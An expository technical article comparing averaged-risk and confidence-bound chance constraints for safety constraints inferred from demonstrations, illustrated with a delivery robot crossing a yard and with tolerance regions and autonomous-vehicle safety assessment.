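# Average Risk or Confidence in a Risk Bound: Two Chance Constraints for Safety Constraints Learned from Data

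## What are the two constraints, and where does the posterior come from?

A safety constraint limits what an automated agent may do while it pursues some other goal. For instance, a delivery robot should bring parcels quickly but must keep off certain ground. People often know such rules but cannot write them down in full, so engineers let the agent infer the constraint from data, either demonstrations by people who follow the rule or feedback on the agent's own behavior. Limited data seldom identify a single constraint, so the inference produces a posterior, which is a probability distribution over candidate constraints given the data.

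The agent still has to act, and its designers have two common ways to limit the risk it runs. A planner can average the probability of breaking the constraint over all the candidate constraints, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and cap that average. Or it can require a posterior probability of at least, say, 95% that the chance of breaking the true constraint is below a cap. Optimisation researchers call both of these chance constraints, but one can allow a plan that the other rules out.

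### Why the data leave the constraint open

Inverse constraint learning recovers a constraint from demonstrations. It starts from the trajectories of an expert who stayed safe and a reward function for the expert's goal (*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, 2025). The inferred constraint forbids highly rewarding behaviour that the expert chose not to take. Scobee and Sastry (2019) use the example of a car in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A general model of cars might include speeds up to 500 km/h, while on one particular road nobody drives faster than 100 km/h. Drivers who want to arrive soon would gain from going faster, so a speed limit is a good explanation, as is a weak engine.

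A demonstration directly shows only that the states it visits are allowed. The evidence about other states is indirect, because the expert may have avoided a state that was forbidden or may have had no reason to go there. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, point out that infinitely many constraints can often explain the same demonstration. In one of their illustrations, the forbidden region is a single box, and one demonstration plus two states known to be safe still leave its upper edges uncertain.

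A very cautious planner could use only the space that every remaining candidate marks as safe, as earlier work did. According to Chou and colleagues, this space can be tiny or fall into disconnected pieces, and then no plan reaches the goal. For a robot arm in a cluttered home, the planner could guarantee a path only if the demonstrations pressed against every one of the many constraints. In practice the planner has to accept some risk, and to do that it needs the probabilities of the different candidates.

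Stronger assumptions narrow the set of possible constraints. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, sort most existing methods into two families. Methods in the first assume that the demonstrations are locally optimal, meaning that no small change would have improved them without breaking a constraint. These methods typically also need the system's equations of motion. Methods in the second don't need those equations but usually have to try out further behaviour, some of which may be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues' method needs only safe demonstrations. It fits a local model of the motion, generates nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward, and treats these as examples of what the constraint forbids. This evidence depends on the assumption that the expert would have taken the better path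 if the constraint had allowed it.

The premise in turn requires a known reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that when the reward is also unknown, various combinations of reward and constraint may explain the same demonstrations. Most methods avoid this problem by assuming that the reward is observable.

Feedback often comes as comparisons, in which a person looks at two trajectories and picks the safer one. Comparisons reveal the order of the trajectories' safety costs but not their size. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) observe that two cost distributions with identical rankings can have different averages, so a policy can satisfy a limit on average cost under one and break it under the other. The standard statistical model of comparisons,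 the Bradley–Terry model, also tends to yield a symmetric distribution of costs, while real safety costs often have a long upper tail because a robot that has collided once is more likely to get into further trouble. A learner that misses this tail underestimates the expected cost. Li and colleagues also collect labels that mark single trajectories as safe or unsafe, but they note that even perfect ranking and perfect classification may not recover the true constraint.

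### From prior and likelihood to posterior

Let θ stand for a hypothesis, one candidate for what the unknown safety constraint is. Let θ* be the true one and D the data. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / Σ p(D | θ′) p(θ′)

The prior p(θ) is the probability of the hypothesis θ before the data are observed. It may reflect expert knowledge or be deliberately uninformative. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability of observing the data D if θ were true. The sum in the denominator runs over all hypotheses and makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. For a continuous range of hypotheses, an integral replaces the sum.

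The likelihood requires a model of how the demonstrator behaves. Scobee and Sastry assume an expert who chooses among the permitted trajectories at random but strongly favours those with high reward. A trajectory ξ with reward R(ξ) has probability e^R(ξ) / Z(θ) if θ permits it and zero if θ forbids it, where Z(θ) is the sum of e^R over all permitted trajectories. The likelihood of several independent demonstrations is the product of these probabilities, so a single demonstration that violates θ eliminates it. Among the remaining hypotheses, the likelihood is greatest for the one with the smallest Z(θ), which is the one that forbids the largest share of the high-reward trajectories the expert never took.

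Chou and colleagues use a coarser likelihood, which is the same for every hypothesis under which the demonstrations are locally optimal and zero for the rest. The data therefore only rule out hypotheses, leaving the relative odds of those that remain unchanged from the prior. For ranked demonstrations, *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) builds the likelihood on a modified Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another increases with the amount by which its reward exceeds the other's, after subtracting penalties for broken constraints from both.

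Scobee and Sastry report only the most likely constraint, whereas Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, infer a posterior distribution over constraints, which keeps information that a single estimate discards. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, draw several samples from the posterior, each a complete candidate constraint, to represent the uncertainty that the existing demonstrations cannot resolve. They then ask the demonstrator for new trajectories where that uncertainty is large.

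A small example shows the update at work. A delivery robot crosses a windy yard that contains a forbidden zone of unknown extent. If the zone is small, it is just a patch in the middle. A medium zone also takes in a strip to the east, and a large one takes in the strip and a corner to the north. Before any data arrive, the designers give the three hypotheses prior probabilities of 0.60, 0.28 and 0.12. Then a human driver who knows the rule steers the robot across the eastern strip. Suppose drivers do so with probability 0.6 if the strip is open to them and with probability 0.1, through inattention, if it is not. Prior times likelihood gives 0.36, 0.028 and 0.012. These add up to 0.40, and division by 0.40 yields the posterior:

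- small: 0.90
- medium: 0.07
- large: 0.03

The drive is strong evidence against both of the larger zones, but it doesn't favor one over the other, since both include the strip. The odds of medium against large were 7 to 3 before the drive and are still 7 to 3 after it. The prior alone determines how the remaining 0.10 of the posterior is divided between them.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and the ordinary chance constraint

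The robot also faces uncertainty about the wind. Even with a map of the zone, nobody could predict whether a gust will push the robot over the boundary this afternoon. Agrell and Dahl (2020), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis*, distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty when studying the probability that engineered structures such as ships and buildings fail. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, and more information could in principle reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty is the inherent variability of the physical process. In the limit of infinite data, the epistemic part of the variance goes to zero, while the aleatory part need not, according to *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (2024). More drives through the yard would show where the zone ends but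 would not make the gusts less variable.

An ordinary chance constraint deals with the aleatory kind. In its usual form, which appears for example in *Two-stage Robust Energy Storage Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2021), it reads

P( h(x, δ) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − ε

Here x is the decision, δ is a random disturbance such as wind, and h(x, δ) ≤ 0 means that the decision satisfies the constraint under that disturbance. The violation probability of x is the probability that h(x, δ) > 0, and the formula limits it to ε. The idea goes back to a 1959 paper by the operations researchers Abraham Charnes and William Cooper. In this form, the rule h is known and only the disturbance is random.

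Other authors use the probability to describe what the planner does not know. *Optimal Control of Dynamic Gas Networks Using Gaussian Processes with Chance-Constraint Reformulation* (2026) requires gas pressure to stay within its limits with a posterior probability of at least 1 − ε. This probability covers uncertainty in a learned model of the network's response, but not uncertainty about future gas demand. Chou and colleagues likewise seek a plan that is safe with probability at least 1 − ε under the planner's belief about the constraint. In these problems, a plan either satisfies or violates the constraint under a given hypothesis, so one threshold is enough. The delivery robot, however, faces both an unknown zone and wind.

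### The two formulas

A violation, from here on, is the event that a run of the policy breaks the constraint at least once. For a given policy, let

v(θ) = P( violation in one run | θ )

be the violation probability if hypothesis θ is true. With θ fixed, this is the quantity that an ordinary chance constraint limits, and the wind is its only source of chance. But θ is uncertain, and so v(θ) is uncertain too: it has a distribution of its own, which follows from the posterior. Agrell and Dahl treat the failure probability of a structure in just this way, as a random quantity whose value depends on the unknown parameters. The two constraints limit different features of that distribution.

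The averaged constraint limits its mean:

E[ v(θ) | D ] = Σ p(θ | D) v(θ) ≤ α

The mean is the average risk. By the law of total probability, it equals the overall probability of a violation in the next run when both the zone and the wind are treated as uncertain. Agrell and Dahl derive the same identity for structures. The limit on this risk is a single number, α.

The confidence constraint limits how much posterior probability lies on hypotheses under which the policy is too risky:

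P( v(θ) ≤ ε | D ) ≥ 1 − β

One checks this constraint by adding up the posterior probabilities of the hypotheses with v(θ) ≤ ε. Equivalently, the upper percentile of v(θ) at level 1 − β must not exceed ε. Agrell and Dahl remark that engineers are typically interested in such upper percentiles because they show whether the epistemic uncertainty is under control.

This formula has two thresholds. The first, ε, limits the probability that chance causes a violation under a fixed hypothesis. For the robot, it is the largest acceptable share of runs in which gusts carry it into the zone. The second, β, limits the total posterior probability of the hypotheses under which the first limit fails, so it concerns uncertainty about the map rather than the weather. A phrase like "safe with 95% probability" could refer to either threshold.

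*Bayesian Chance Constrained Optimization* (Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao, 2021) includes a staffing problem with the same structure. A manager must choose the number of servers for a queue without knowing how fast customers arrive or how long it takes to serve them. The fraction of customers who have to wait must stay within a limit α, with posterior probability at least β. (Their α and β correspond to ε and 1 − β here.) Jaiswal and colleagues simulated a queue in which 16 customers arrive in the average time one server takes to serve one, and they inferred both rates from up to 2,000 observations. Raising the required posterior probability from 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.9 increased the number of servers in the solution, as a hedge against having misjudged the rates. As the data accumulated, the recommended number approached what a manager who knew the rates would choose.

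Research on optimisation from random samples uses similar terms, which can be confusing. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (2024) distinguishes "two-level" bounds, which pair a risk level with a confidence, from "one-level" results about the expected probability of violation. The confidence in a two-level bound is a probability over the random draw of the samples, whereas the confidence constraint uses a posterior probability given the observed data.

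### First verdicts on three routes

The robot can cross the yard by three routes. The shortcut passes close to the northern corner. Its violation probability is 0.001 if the zone is small or medium, but 0.4 if it is large, because gusts then push the robot into the zone. The ordinary route runs beside the eastern strip and has a violation probability of 0.002 if the zone is small and 0.05 if it is medium or large. A long detour has a violation probability of 0.002 for every zone size. The designers set α = ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, so a route passes the averaged constraint if its average risk is at most 0.01, and passes the confidence constraint if the posterior probability that v(θ) ≤ 0.01 is at least 0.95.

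| Route | v if small (0.90) | v if medium (0.07) | v if large (0.03) | Average risk | P(v(θ) ≤ 0.01) | Averaged constraint | Confidence constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.013 | 0.97 | fails | passes |
| Ordinary route | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0068 | 0.90 | passes | fails |
| Long detour | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1.00 | passes | passes |

The shortcut's average risk is 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.07 × 0.001 + 0.03 × 0.40 = 0.01297, which is above the limit. Nearly all of this, 0.012, comes from the improbable large zone. The shortcut still satisfies the confidence constraint, because the large zone's posterior probability of 0.03 is within the 0.05 that β allows. The ordinary route's average risk is 0.90 × 0.002 + 0.07 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0068, which is below the limit. But it fails the confidence constraint, because its violation probability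 is 0.05, five times ε, under two hypotheses whose combined probability of 0.10 is more than β allows.

A planner that used only the most probable hypothesis would rank the shortcut as the safest route, at 0.001. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) makes the related point that a planner that enforces a constraint only at the posterior mean of the parameters does not explicitly control the probability of violation under the full posterior.

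The table also shows what each threshold does. If the designers tighten β from 0.05 to 0.02, the shortcut fails the confidence constraint because the large zone's 0.03 exceeds the new β. If they instead keep β at 0.05 and relax ε from 0.01 to 0.05, the ordinary route passes with a posterior probability of 1, while the shortcut's stays at 0.97.

Neither constraint is always stricter than the other. The average risk depends on the size of v(θ) under each hypothesis, while the confidence constraint depends only on whether v(θ) exceeds ε. If the shortcut were certain to cause a violation when the zone is large, its average risk would rise from 0.013 to 0.031, but its confidence would stay at 0.97 and it would still pass the confidence constraint. If better wheels cut the ordinary route's violation probability under the two larger zones from 0.05 to 0.011, its average risk would drop to 0.0029,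 but its confidence would stay at 0.90 and it would still fail the confidence constraint.

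## What does each constraint promise about one run and about many?

### The next run and the long run

Under the averaged constraint, the probability that the next run ends in a violation is at most α, given the data and the prior. An engineer with the same data but a different prior would therefore compute a different average risk for the same route.

The confidence constraint concerns v(θ*), the violation probability under the true constraint. Suppose the robot repeats a route many times while the zone stays the same and the gusts vary independently from run to run. By the law of large numbers, the share of runs with a violation tends to v(θ*). A policy that satisfies the confidence constraint therefore has a long-run violation rate of at most ε, with posterior probability at least 1 − β. The hypotheses under which the rate exceeds ε have total posterior probability at most β, but if the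 true constraint is one of them, the rate could be as high as 1.

The average risk usually differs from this long-run rate. On the shortcut, the rate settles at 0.001 with posterior probability 0.97 and at 0.40 with posterior probability 0.03, so repeated runs in this yard would never settle at the average risk of 0.013. That average is the violation frequency across many yards whose zones vary in the proportions the posterior assigns. If 10,000 robots each took the shortcut once, each in a different yard, about 130 would commit a violation, about 120 of them in the 300 yards with a large zone.

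Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, study the same kind of uncertainty in safety-critical systems, such as flight software and nuclear protection systems. The distribution of a system's failure probability can describe real differences across a supply of nominally identical products, but for a single piece of software with unknown design faults, it describes the assessor's uncertainty about that one product. The delivery robot is in the second situation because there is only one yard and its zone has only one true extent.

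If the robot keeps using the same route, the expected number of violations in N runs is N times the average risk, even though all the runs share the same zone. The averaged constraint therefore limits the expected number to Nα, which is one violation in 100 runs at α = 0.01. The actual number can be far from this average. For the shortcut, the expected number is 1.3 in 100 runs, but the robot would commit about 40 violations if the zone were large and most likely none if it were not.

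### Tolerance regions, the same pair in statistics

Statisticians in quality control have long worked with two guarantees of the same form as these constraints. A drug manufacturer, for example, measures the potency of some tablets and wants a range that will contain the potency of future tablets. Individual tablets vary, and the manufacturer knows their distribution only from the sample. A range that allows for both sources of uncertainty is called a tolerance interval, or a tolerance region when the measurement has several dimensions.

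The two sources permit two definitions, which Chen and van der Vaart (2022), in *Bayesian tolerance regions, with an application to linear mixed models*, set side by side. Let X be the past measurements, R the region computed from them, and Q_θ(R) the probability that a future measurement falls in R if θ is the true description of the process. This probability is the *content* of the region. With letters chosen to match the two safety constraints, an expectation tolerance region satisfies

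E[ Q_θ(R) | X ] ≥ 1 − α

and a content-and-confidence region satisfies

P( Q_θ(R) ≥ 1 − ε | X ) ≥ 1 − β

The first region contains the next measurement with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over the posterior. The second has posterior probability at least 1 − β of being a region that contains a measurement with probability at least 1 − ε. Replacing 1 − Q_θ(R), the probability that a measurement falls outside the region, with v(θ) gives the averaged constraint and the confidence constraint, respectively. The statistician adjusts the region for a fixed process, but the planner adjusts the robot's behavior to suit a fixed forbidden region.

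Chen and van der Vaart also write both definitions as a single formula, which requires the posterior average of some function of the content to reach a set level. For the expectation region, the function is the content itself, so any increase in content raises the average. For the content-and-confidence region, the function is 1 if the content is at least 1 − ε and 0 otherwise, so an increase raises the average only if it crosses that threshold. They add that a region meets the second definition exactly when the hypotheses under which its content is at least 1 − ε form a credible set, a set holding the required share of the posterior. The confidence constraint accepts the robot's shortcut because the small and medium zones together form a 97% credible set.

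According to Chen and van der Vaart, the Bayesian definitions date back to at least 1964, when the statistician John Aitchison derived content-and-confidence regions from a utility argument. He later extended his discussion to expectation regions, which are a natural way to build Bayesian prediction intervals. Both kinds of region also have frequentist versions, in which the probability refers to repeated datasets rather than the posterior.

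Chen and van der Vaart report that the pharmaceutical industry appears to prefer the content-and-confidence form. One plausible reason is that a manufacturer makes many tablets with the same process, so the share that falls outside the range matters more than whether the next tablet does. *Tolerance Intervals Using Dirichlet Processes* (Choi, Pourmohamad and Sansó, 2025) nevertheless develops both forms for pharmaceutical use and describes them as answers to distinct but related questions.

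One of their examples shows roughly how much the choice matters. With 100 measurements and no assumption about the shape of the distribution, the standard upper limit for covering at least 95% of the population with 95% confidence is the second-largest measurement. A limit that only has to cover 95% on average can be lower. The expected share of the population below the m-th smallest of n measurements is m/(n + 1), so the fifth-largest measurement is enough. With 1,000 measurements, Choi and colleagues use the 962nd smallest for the confidence form, while the averaged form needs only the 951st. The two limits get closer with more data because there is less uncertainty about the distribution.

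### A hundred runs in the same yard

A planner that sends the robot out every day may care most about the probability of any violation over the whole series. For a fixed hypothesis, and with independent gusts, the probability that N runs all stay safe is (1 − v(θ))^N. Averaging over the posterior gives

P( at least one violation in N runs | D ) = 1 − E[ (1 − v)^N | D ]

It is tempting to put the average risk in place of v and compute 1 − (1 − E[v])^N instead. This gives an upper bound. The function (1 − v)^N is convex in v, which means that its graph curves upwards, and Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The true probability of a fully safe series is therefore at least (1 − E[v])^N. Strigini and Wright prove this bound together with one on the other side:

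E[v] ≤ P( at least one violation in N runs | D ) ≤ 1 − (1 − E[v])^N

If the average risk is 0.01, the probability of at least one violation in 100 runs can be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.634. It is highest, at 1 − 0.99^100 = 0.634, for a policy whose violation probability per run, v, is certain to be 0.01. It is lowest, at 0.01, for a policy that has v = 1 with posterior probability 0.01 and v = 0 otherwise, but if one run of that policy violates the constraint, all 100 do. The expected number of violations is one for both policies.

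Both policies satisfy both constraints under the designers' settings of α = ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05. Each has an average risk of 0.01, and the posterior probability that v(θ) ≤ 0.01 is 1 for the first and 0.99 for the second. To limit the chance of any violation in 100 runs, a designer would have to impose that limit separately or choose much stricter thresholds.

The robot's three routes show the same effect in a milder form. The last column of the table is calculated as if the average risk were the true violation probability.

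| Route | Average risk | Expected violations in 100 runs | Chance of at least one | Chance computed from the average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.013 | 1.3 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Ordinary route | 0.0068 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Long detour | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The shortcut has almost twice the average risk of the ordinary route but less than half its chance of any violation in 100 runs. If the zone is large, a violation in 100 runs on the shortcut is practically certain, but this case adds only 0.03 to the shortcut's total chance of a violation. Under the most probable hypothesis, the violation probability per run is 0.002 on the ordinary route and 0.001 on the shortcut, a difference that adds up over 100 runs. There is also a further 0.10 posterior probability of zones where a violation on the ordinary route is almost certain eventually. The ordinary route has the lower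 chance of any violation for up to five runs, and the shortcut does from six runs on. From 31 runs on, the shortcut's chance is also lower than that of the long detour, the only route that satisfies both constraints.

Strigini and Wright give a more extreme case. A system with a failure probability known to be very close to 0.0001 gets through 1,000 uses without a failure with probability 0.905. Another system has a mean failure probability 100 times as high, at 0.01, but it is almost certainly either perfect or useless, so it gets through the same 1,000 uses with probability close to 0.99. They also show that the system with the lower mean is sure to have the lower chance of any failure only for a number of uses up to roughly the ratio of the two means. That ratio is 1.9 for the shortcut and the ordinary route, so the ranking is guaranteed for little more than a single run.

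Whether the chance of any violation is the right measure depends on what happens after the first one. Strigini and Wright consider catastrophic failures, after which the operator withdraws the system or changes its design, so the same version never fails again. If the delivery robot's operator learns of the first violation and stops the robot, the shortcut leads to one violation under the large-zone hypothesis instead of about 40. But a robot that learned its constraint from other people's driving may have no sensor to detect that it has entered the zone, and if nobody complains, it will continue. The expected number of violations is then more relevant, and the shortcut has the highest number of the three routes.

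The upper bound from Jensen's inequality is still useful because it never understates the risk. A designer who wants at most a 5% chance of any violation in 100 runs can set α to about 0.0005, and every policy that satisfies this averaged constraint will meet the goal. But Strigini and Wright point out that the bound can exaggerate the risk by orders of magnitude and lead to the rejection of systems that are quite safe. Under the confidence constraint, with posterior probability at least 1 − β, the chance of any violation in N runs is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^N.

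### Why the runs are dependent

Given the zone, the gusts are independent of one another. But for a planner that doesn't know the zone, the runs are dependent, because a violation today makes a large zone more probable, which raises the probability of a violation tomorrow. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) gave structural engineers an early general warning that epistemic uncertainty can introduce dependence among random events, and that an analyst who treats all the uncertainty as aleatory may overlook it.

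The dependence lowers some risks and raises others. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, gives the probability that two components both fail as the product of their separate failure probabilities plus the covariance of the two failures. When the covariance is positive, assuming independence overestimates the chance that at least one component fails and underestimates the chance that both do.

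Suppose the delivery company sends two robots by the shortcut with identical parcels so that at least one gets through. Each has a 0.013 chance of a violation. Because both cross the same yard, the probability that both fail is E[v²] = 0.0048, almost 29 times the 0.00017 that independence would imply. The chance that at least one fails is 0.021, somewhat lower than the 0.026 under independence. The second robot gives much less protection than the average risk suggests, because a hypothesis that makes the first likely to fail makes the second likely to fail too.

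The same calculation works for a failure rate per hour. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses the averaged form for a car's lane-keeping function and considers 2,000 hours of data without a failure. With a prior flat over all possible rates, the posterior is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/2,000, or 0.0005 failures per hour. If the limit is 0.001 per hour, the mean is below it, but the posterior probability that the rate is below it is only 0.86, so a confidence constraint at the 95% level would fail. The probability of no failure in the next 2,000 hours is 0.50, whereas treating the mean as the true rate would give 0.37.

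All these figures assume that failures are independent once the hypothesis is fixed. This may be wrong for the robot, since a windy afternoon can affect several runs in a row. Shared weather would then be a second source of dependence, in addition to the shared zone. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) makes the same independence assumption about the successive miles driven by an autonomous vehicle, and lists correlated failures as something its model does not yet include.

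### What one more run does to the guarantees

Each run also provides data. Suppose someone tells the robot after every trip whether it broke the rule. If it takes the shortcut once and commits a violation, Bayes' rule raises the posterior probability of the large zone from 0.03 to

0.03 × 0.40 / 0.01297 ≈ 0.93

The average risk of the shortcut rises from 0.013 to 0.37, and the posterior probability that v(θ) ≤ 0.01 drops from 0.97 to 0.07. The shortcut passed the confidence constraint in the morning but now fails both constraints. After a safe trip, the large zone's probability instead falls to 0.018 and the average risk to 0.0083, so the shortcut satisfies the averaged constraint, which it failed before the trip.

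These two possible changes balance exactly. The violation has probability 0.01297 and the safe trip 0.98703, so the expected average risk after the run is

0.01297 × 0.370 + 0.98703 × 0.0083 ≈ 0.013

which is its present value. This holds for any fixed policy and any kind of new data, by the law of total expectation:

E[ E[ v | D, new data ] | D ] = E[ v | D ]

A process with this property is called a martingale. The posterior probability that v(θ) ≤ ε is also a martingale, since it too is a posterior average. Under the planner's current posterior, more data will therefore not, on average, make a given route look safer or riskier than it does today. The current assessment should already include any change that could be predicted.

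A policy that meets a constraint now can therefore fail it after new data arrive, even if the calculation was correct. The ordinary route meets the averaged constraint with an average risk of 0.0068. One more safe run would lower this only slightly, to 0.0066, but one violation would raise it to 0.037, well above the limit. Policies that are probably safe typically show this pattern of frequent small decreases in average risk and rare large increases.

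Large increases are unlikely. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a non-negative martingale, such as the average risk here, ever reaches a level c is at most its current value divided by c. If a policy has an average risk of 0.01, there is at most a 10% chance that later data will ever raise it to 0.1 or above. Likewise, if hypotheses that break the limit ε have a total posterior probability of 0.05 now, there is at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 0.5. These chances are calculated under the same prior and likelihood as the posterior.

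New data can raise the estimated risk while reducing the uncertainty about it. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, analyze a structure that fails when the load on it exceeds its strength. With uncertain means and standard deviations for both, the expected failure probability was 0.022, and the 95% interval for the failure probability had an upper end of 0.162. They then updated the model with five hypothetical pairs of measurements, in which the structure was weaker and the load heavier than the prior suggested. The spread of the failure probability relative to its mean fell by 63%, but the upper end of the interval rose to 0.236. A requirement that the failure probability stay below 0.2 with a posterior probability of 0.975 would have been met before the update but not after it.

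### Extending operation step by step

Safe runs are evidence, so an operator can start small and expand. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) develops this idea for autonomous vehicles. The paper starts from the problem that supporting a confidence statement about a very low accident rate takes an impractical amount of driving. In the United States, human drivers cause about one fatality per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence, in the classical sense, that a vehicle does no worse would take 275 million miles without a fatality. A Bayesian assessor who was already 90% confident that the vehicle was a hundred times safer than this target would still need 69 million miles.

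Bishop and colleagues therefore turn to a more modest claim about a limited period, such as a 90% probability that a fleet will have no accidents caused by its self-driving functions in the next year. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* had recommended decisions of this type two years earlier. The claim directly limits the chance of any violation in N runs. This makes it different from both the averaged constraint and the confidence constraint, except when N = 1, where it is the same as the averaged one. Bishop and colleagues define the confidence horizon as the largest N for which the chance stays within an accepted limit.

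With a limit of 5%, the robot's horizon is 8 runs on the ordinary route, 20 on the shortcut and 25 on the long detour. If the robot then makes 20 safe runs on the shortcut, the large zone is practically ruled out and the horizon for further runs there grows to 51. Twenty safe runs on the detour would leave its horizon at 25, because the detour has the same violation probability under every hypothesis. Strigini and Wright make the general point that test results don't change a failure probability that is known for certain, whereas any uncertain one with the same mean improves after a test without failures.

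The confidence constraint also becomes easier to satisfy as safe runs accumulate. The ordinary route starts with a posterior probability of 0.90 that v(θ) ≤ 0.01, and it takes 16 safe runs in a row to raise that probability above 0.95. The chance of at least one violation during those 16 runs is 0.084, so a planner that tested the route to satisfy the constraint would take a considerable risk. Demonstrations by a human driver could provide some of the same information without that risk.

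For a growing fleet, the horizon in runs has to be converted into calendar time. Bishop and colleagues show that this horizon grows more slowly in calendar time than for a fleet of constant size, because more vehicles use up the permitted runs sooner. An operator can keep the risk within the chosen limit by controlling how fast the fleet grows.

All of this applies to a fixed policy. If the planner changes the robot's route or software, v(θ) becomes a different function, and safe runs under the old policy are only indirect evidence about the new one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites methods for using the earlier evidence after such a change, including one that assumes the new version is an improvement.

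A planner that learns will often change its policy deliberately, and the two constraints then behave differently. Suppose the planner updates the posterior before every run and always picks a policy whose average risk is at most α. The next run then has a violation probability of at most α, whatever happened in earlier runs. Over N runs, the expected number of violations is still at most Nα and the chance of at least one is at most 1 − (1 − α)^N, however often the planner switches policies.

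With the confidence constraint, the allowance β covers a whole series of runs only if the policy stays the same. The policy is then too risky under the same hypotheses in every run, and their total posterior probability at the start is at most β. A different policy may be too risky under different hypotheses. Suppose the robot alternates between two new routes. One is too risky only if the zone extends to the west, and the other only if it extends to the south. These two hypotheses are mutually exclusive, and each has a posterior probability of 0.04. Each route passes with β = 0.05, but the probability that one of the two is too risky is 0.08, so there is less than 95% confidence that both have a long-run violation rate below ε.

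## When do the two constraints agree, and how far apart can they be?

The robot's shortcut satisfies only the confidence constraint, and the ordinary route satisfies only the averaged one. The two constraints can disagree like this only under certain conditions, and even then the average risk and the posterior confidence each restrict the values the other can take.

### Conditions for agreement

In some problems the hypothesis alone settles whether a run breaks the constraint, so v(θ) is 0 or 1 for every θ. The plans of Chou and colleagues are of this type, since nothing in them is random once the constraint is known. Let q be the posterior probability of the hypotheses with v(θ) = 1. Then

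E[ v(θ) | D ] = q · 1 + (1 − q) · 0 = q

P( v(θ) ≤ ε | D ) = 1 − q, for every ε below 1

The averaged constraint reduces to q ≤ α and the confidence constraint to q ≤ β. If α = β, they are the same constraint, and ε has no effect. On a windless day, for example, a path straight across the eastern strip is certain to break the rule if the zone is medium or large. Its q is 0.10, so it fails both constraints at α = β = 0.05. The designers actually set α = 0.01 and β = 0.05, so a windless path through the northern corner, with q = 0.03, would fail the averaged constraint and pass the confidence constraint, but only because the two limits on q differ.

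With only a little randomness, the average risk stays close to q. If v(θ) is always within δ of 0 or 1, and ε lies between δ and 1 − δ, the two differ by at most δ.

The constraints also agree when the posterior puts all its probability on a single hypothesis, which is θ* if the inference is right. The average risk is then v(θ*), and the posterior probability that v(θ) ≤ ε is 1 if v(θ*) ≤ ε and 0 otherwise. One constraint therefore requires v(θ*) to be at most α, and the other requires it to be at most ε. If α = ε, these requirements are the same, and β has no effect. This also holds when the planner doesn't know the zone, as long as v(θ) is the same under every hypothesis, as it is for the long detour.

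With suitably matched thresholds, the constraints can disagree about a policy only if there is both aleatory uncertainty (chance affects the policy's runs) and epistemic uncertainty (its violation probability depends on the unknown constraint). No single value of α can replace the pair ε and β, because α has to equal β when all the uncertainty is epistemic and ε when all of it is aleatory.

### Converting one limit into the other

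A strict enough averaged constraint implies the confidence constraint, by Markov's inequality. Hypotheses with v(θ) ≥ ε contribute at least ε times their posterior probability to the average risk, and the others contribute at least zero. Therefore

ε · P( v(θ) ≥ ε | D ) ≤ E[ v(θ) | D ] ≤ α

and dividing by ε gives P( v(θ) ≥ ε | D ) ≤ α/ε. If α = εβ, the right-hand side is β, so the confidence constraint holds. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, this α is 0.0005, a twentieth of the limit that the robot's designers chose.

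A limit on the average risk looser than εβ would not guarantee that the confidence constraint holds. If v(θ) is ε with probability β and 0 otherwise, the average risk is εβ. The policy passes because the confidence constraint permits v(θ) = ε, but slightly raising both the value and its probability makes it fail. For example, let ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, so that εβ = 0.0005. If v(θ) is 0.0101 with probability 0.051 and 0 otherwise, the average risk is only 0.000515, but the posterior probability that v(θ) ≤ 0.01 is 0.949, below the required 0.95.

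In the other direction, the confidence constraint limits the average risk. Hypotheses with v(θ) ≤ ε contribute at most ε times their probability, and the rest, with a total probability of at most β, can have a v(θ) of up to 1. The average is largest when the rest have the full β:

E[ v(θ) | D ] ≤ ε(1 − β) + β = ε + β(1 − ε)

With the same thresholds, the bound is 0.0595. A policy reaches it if its violation probability is 0.01 with posterior probability 0.95 and 1 with posterior probability 0.05. Such a policy passes the confidence constraint even though its next run has nearly a 6% chance of a violation.

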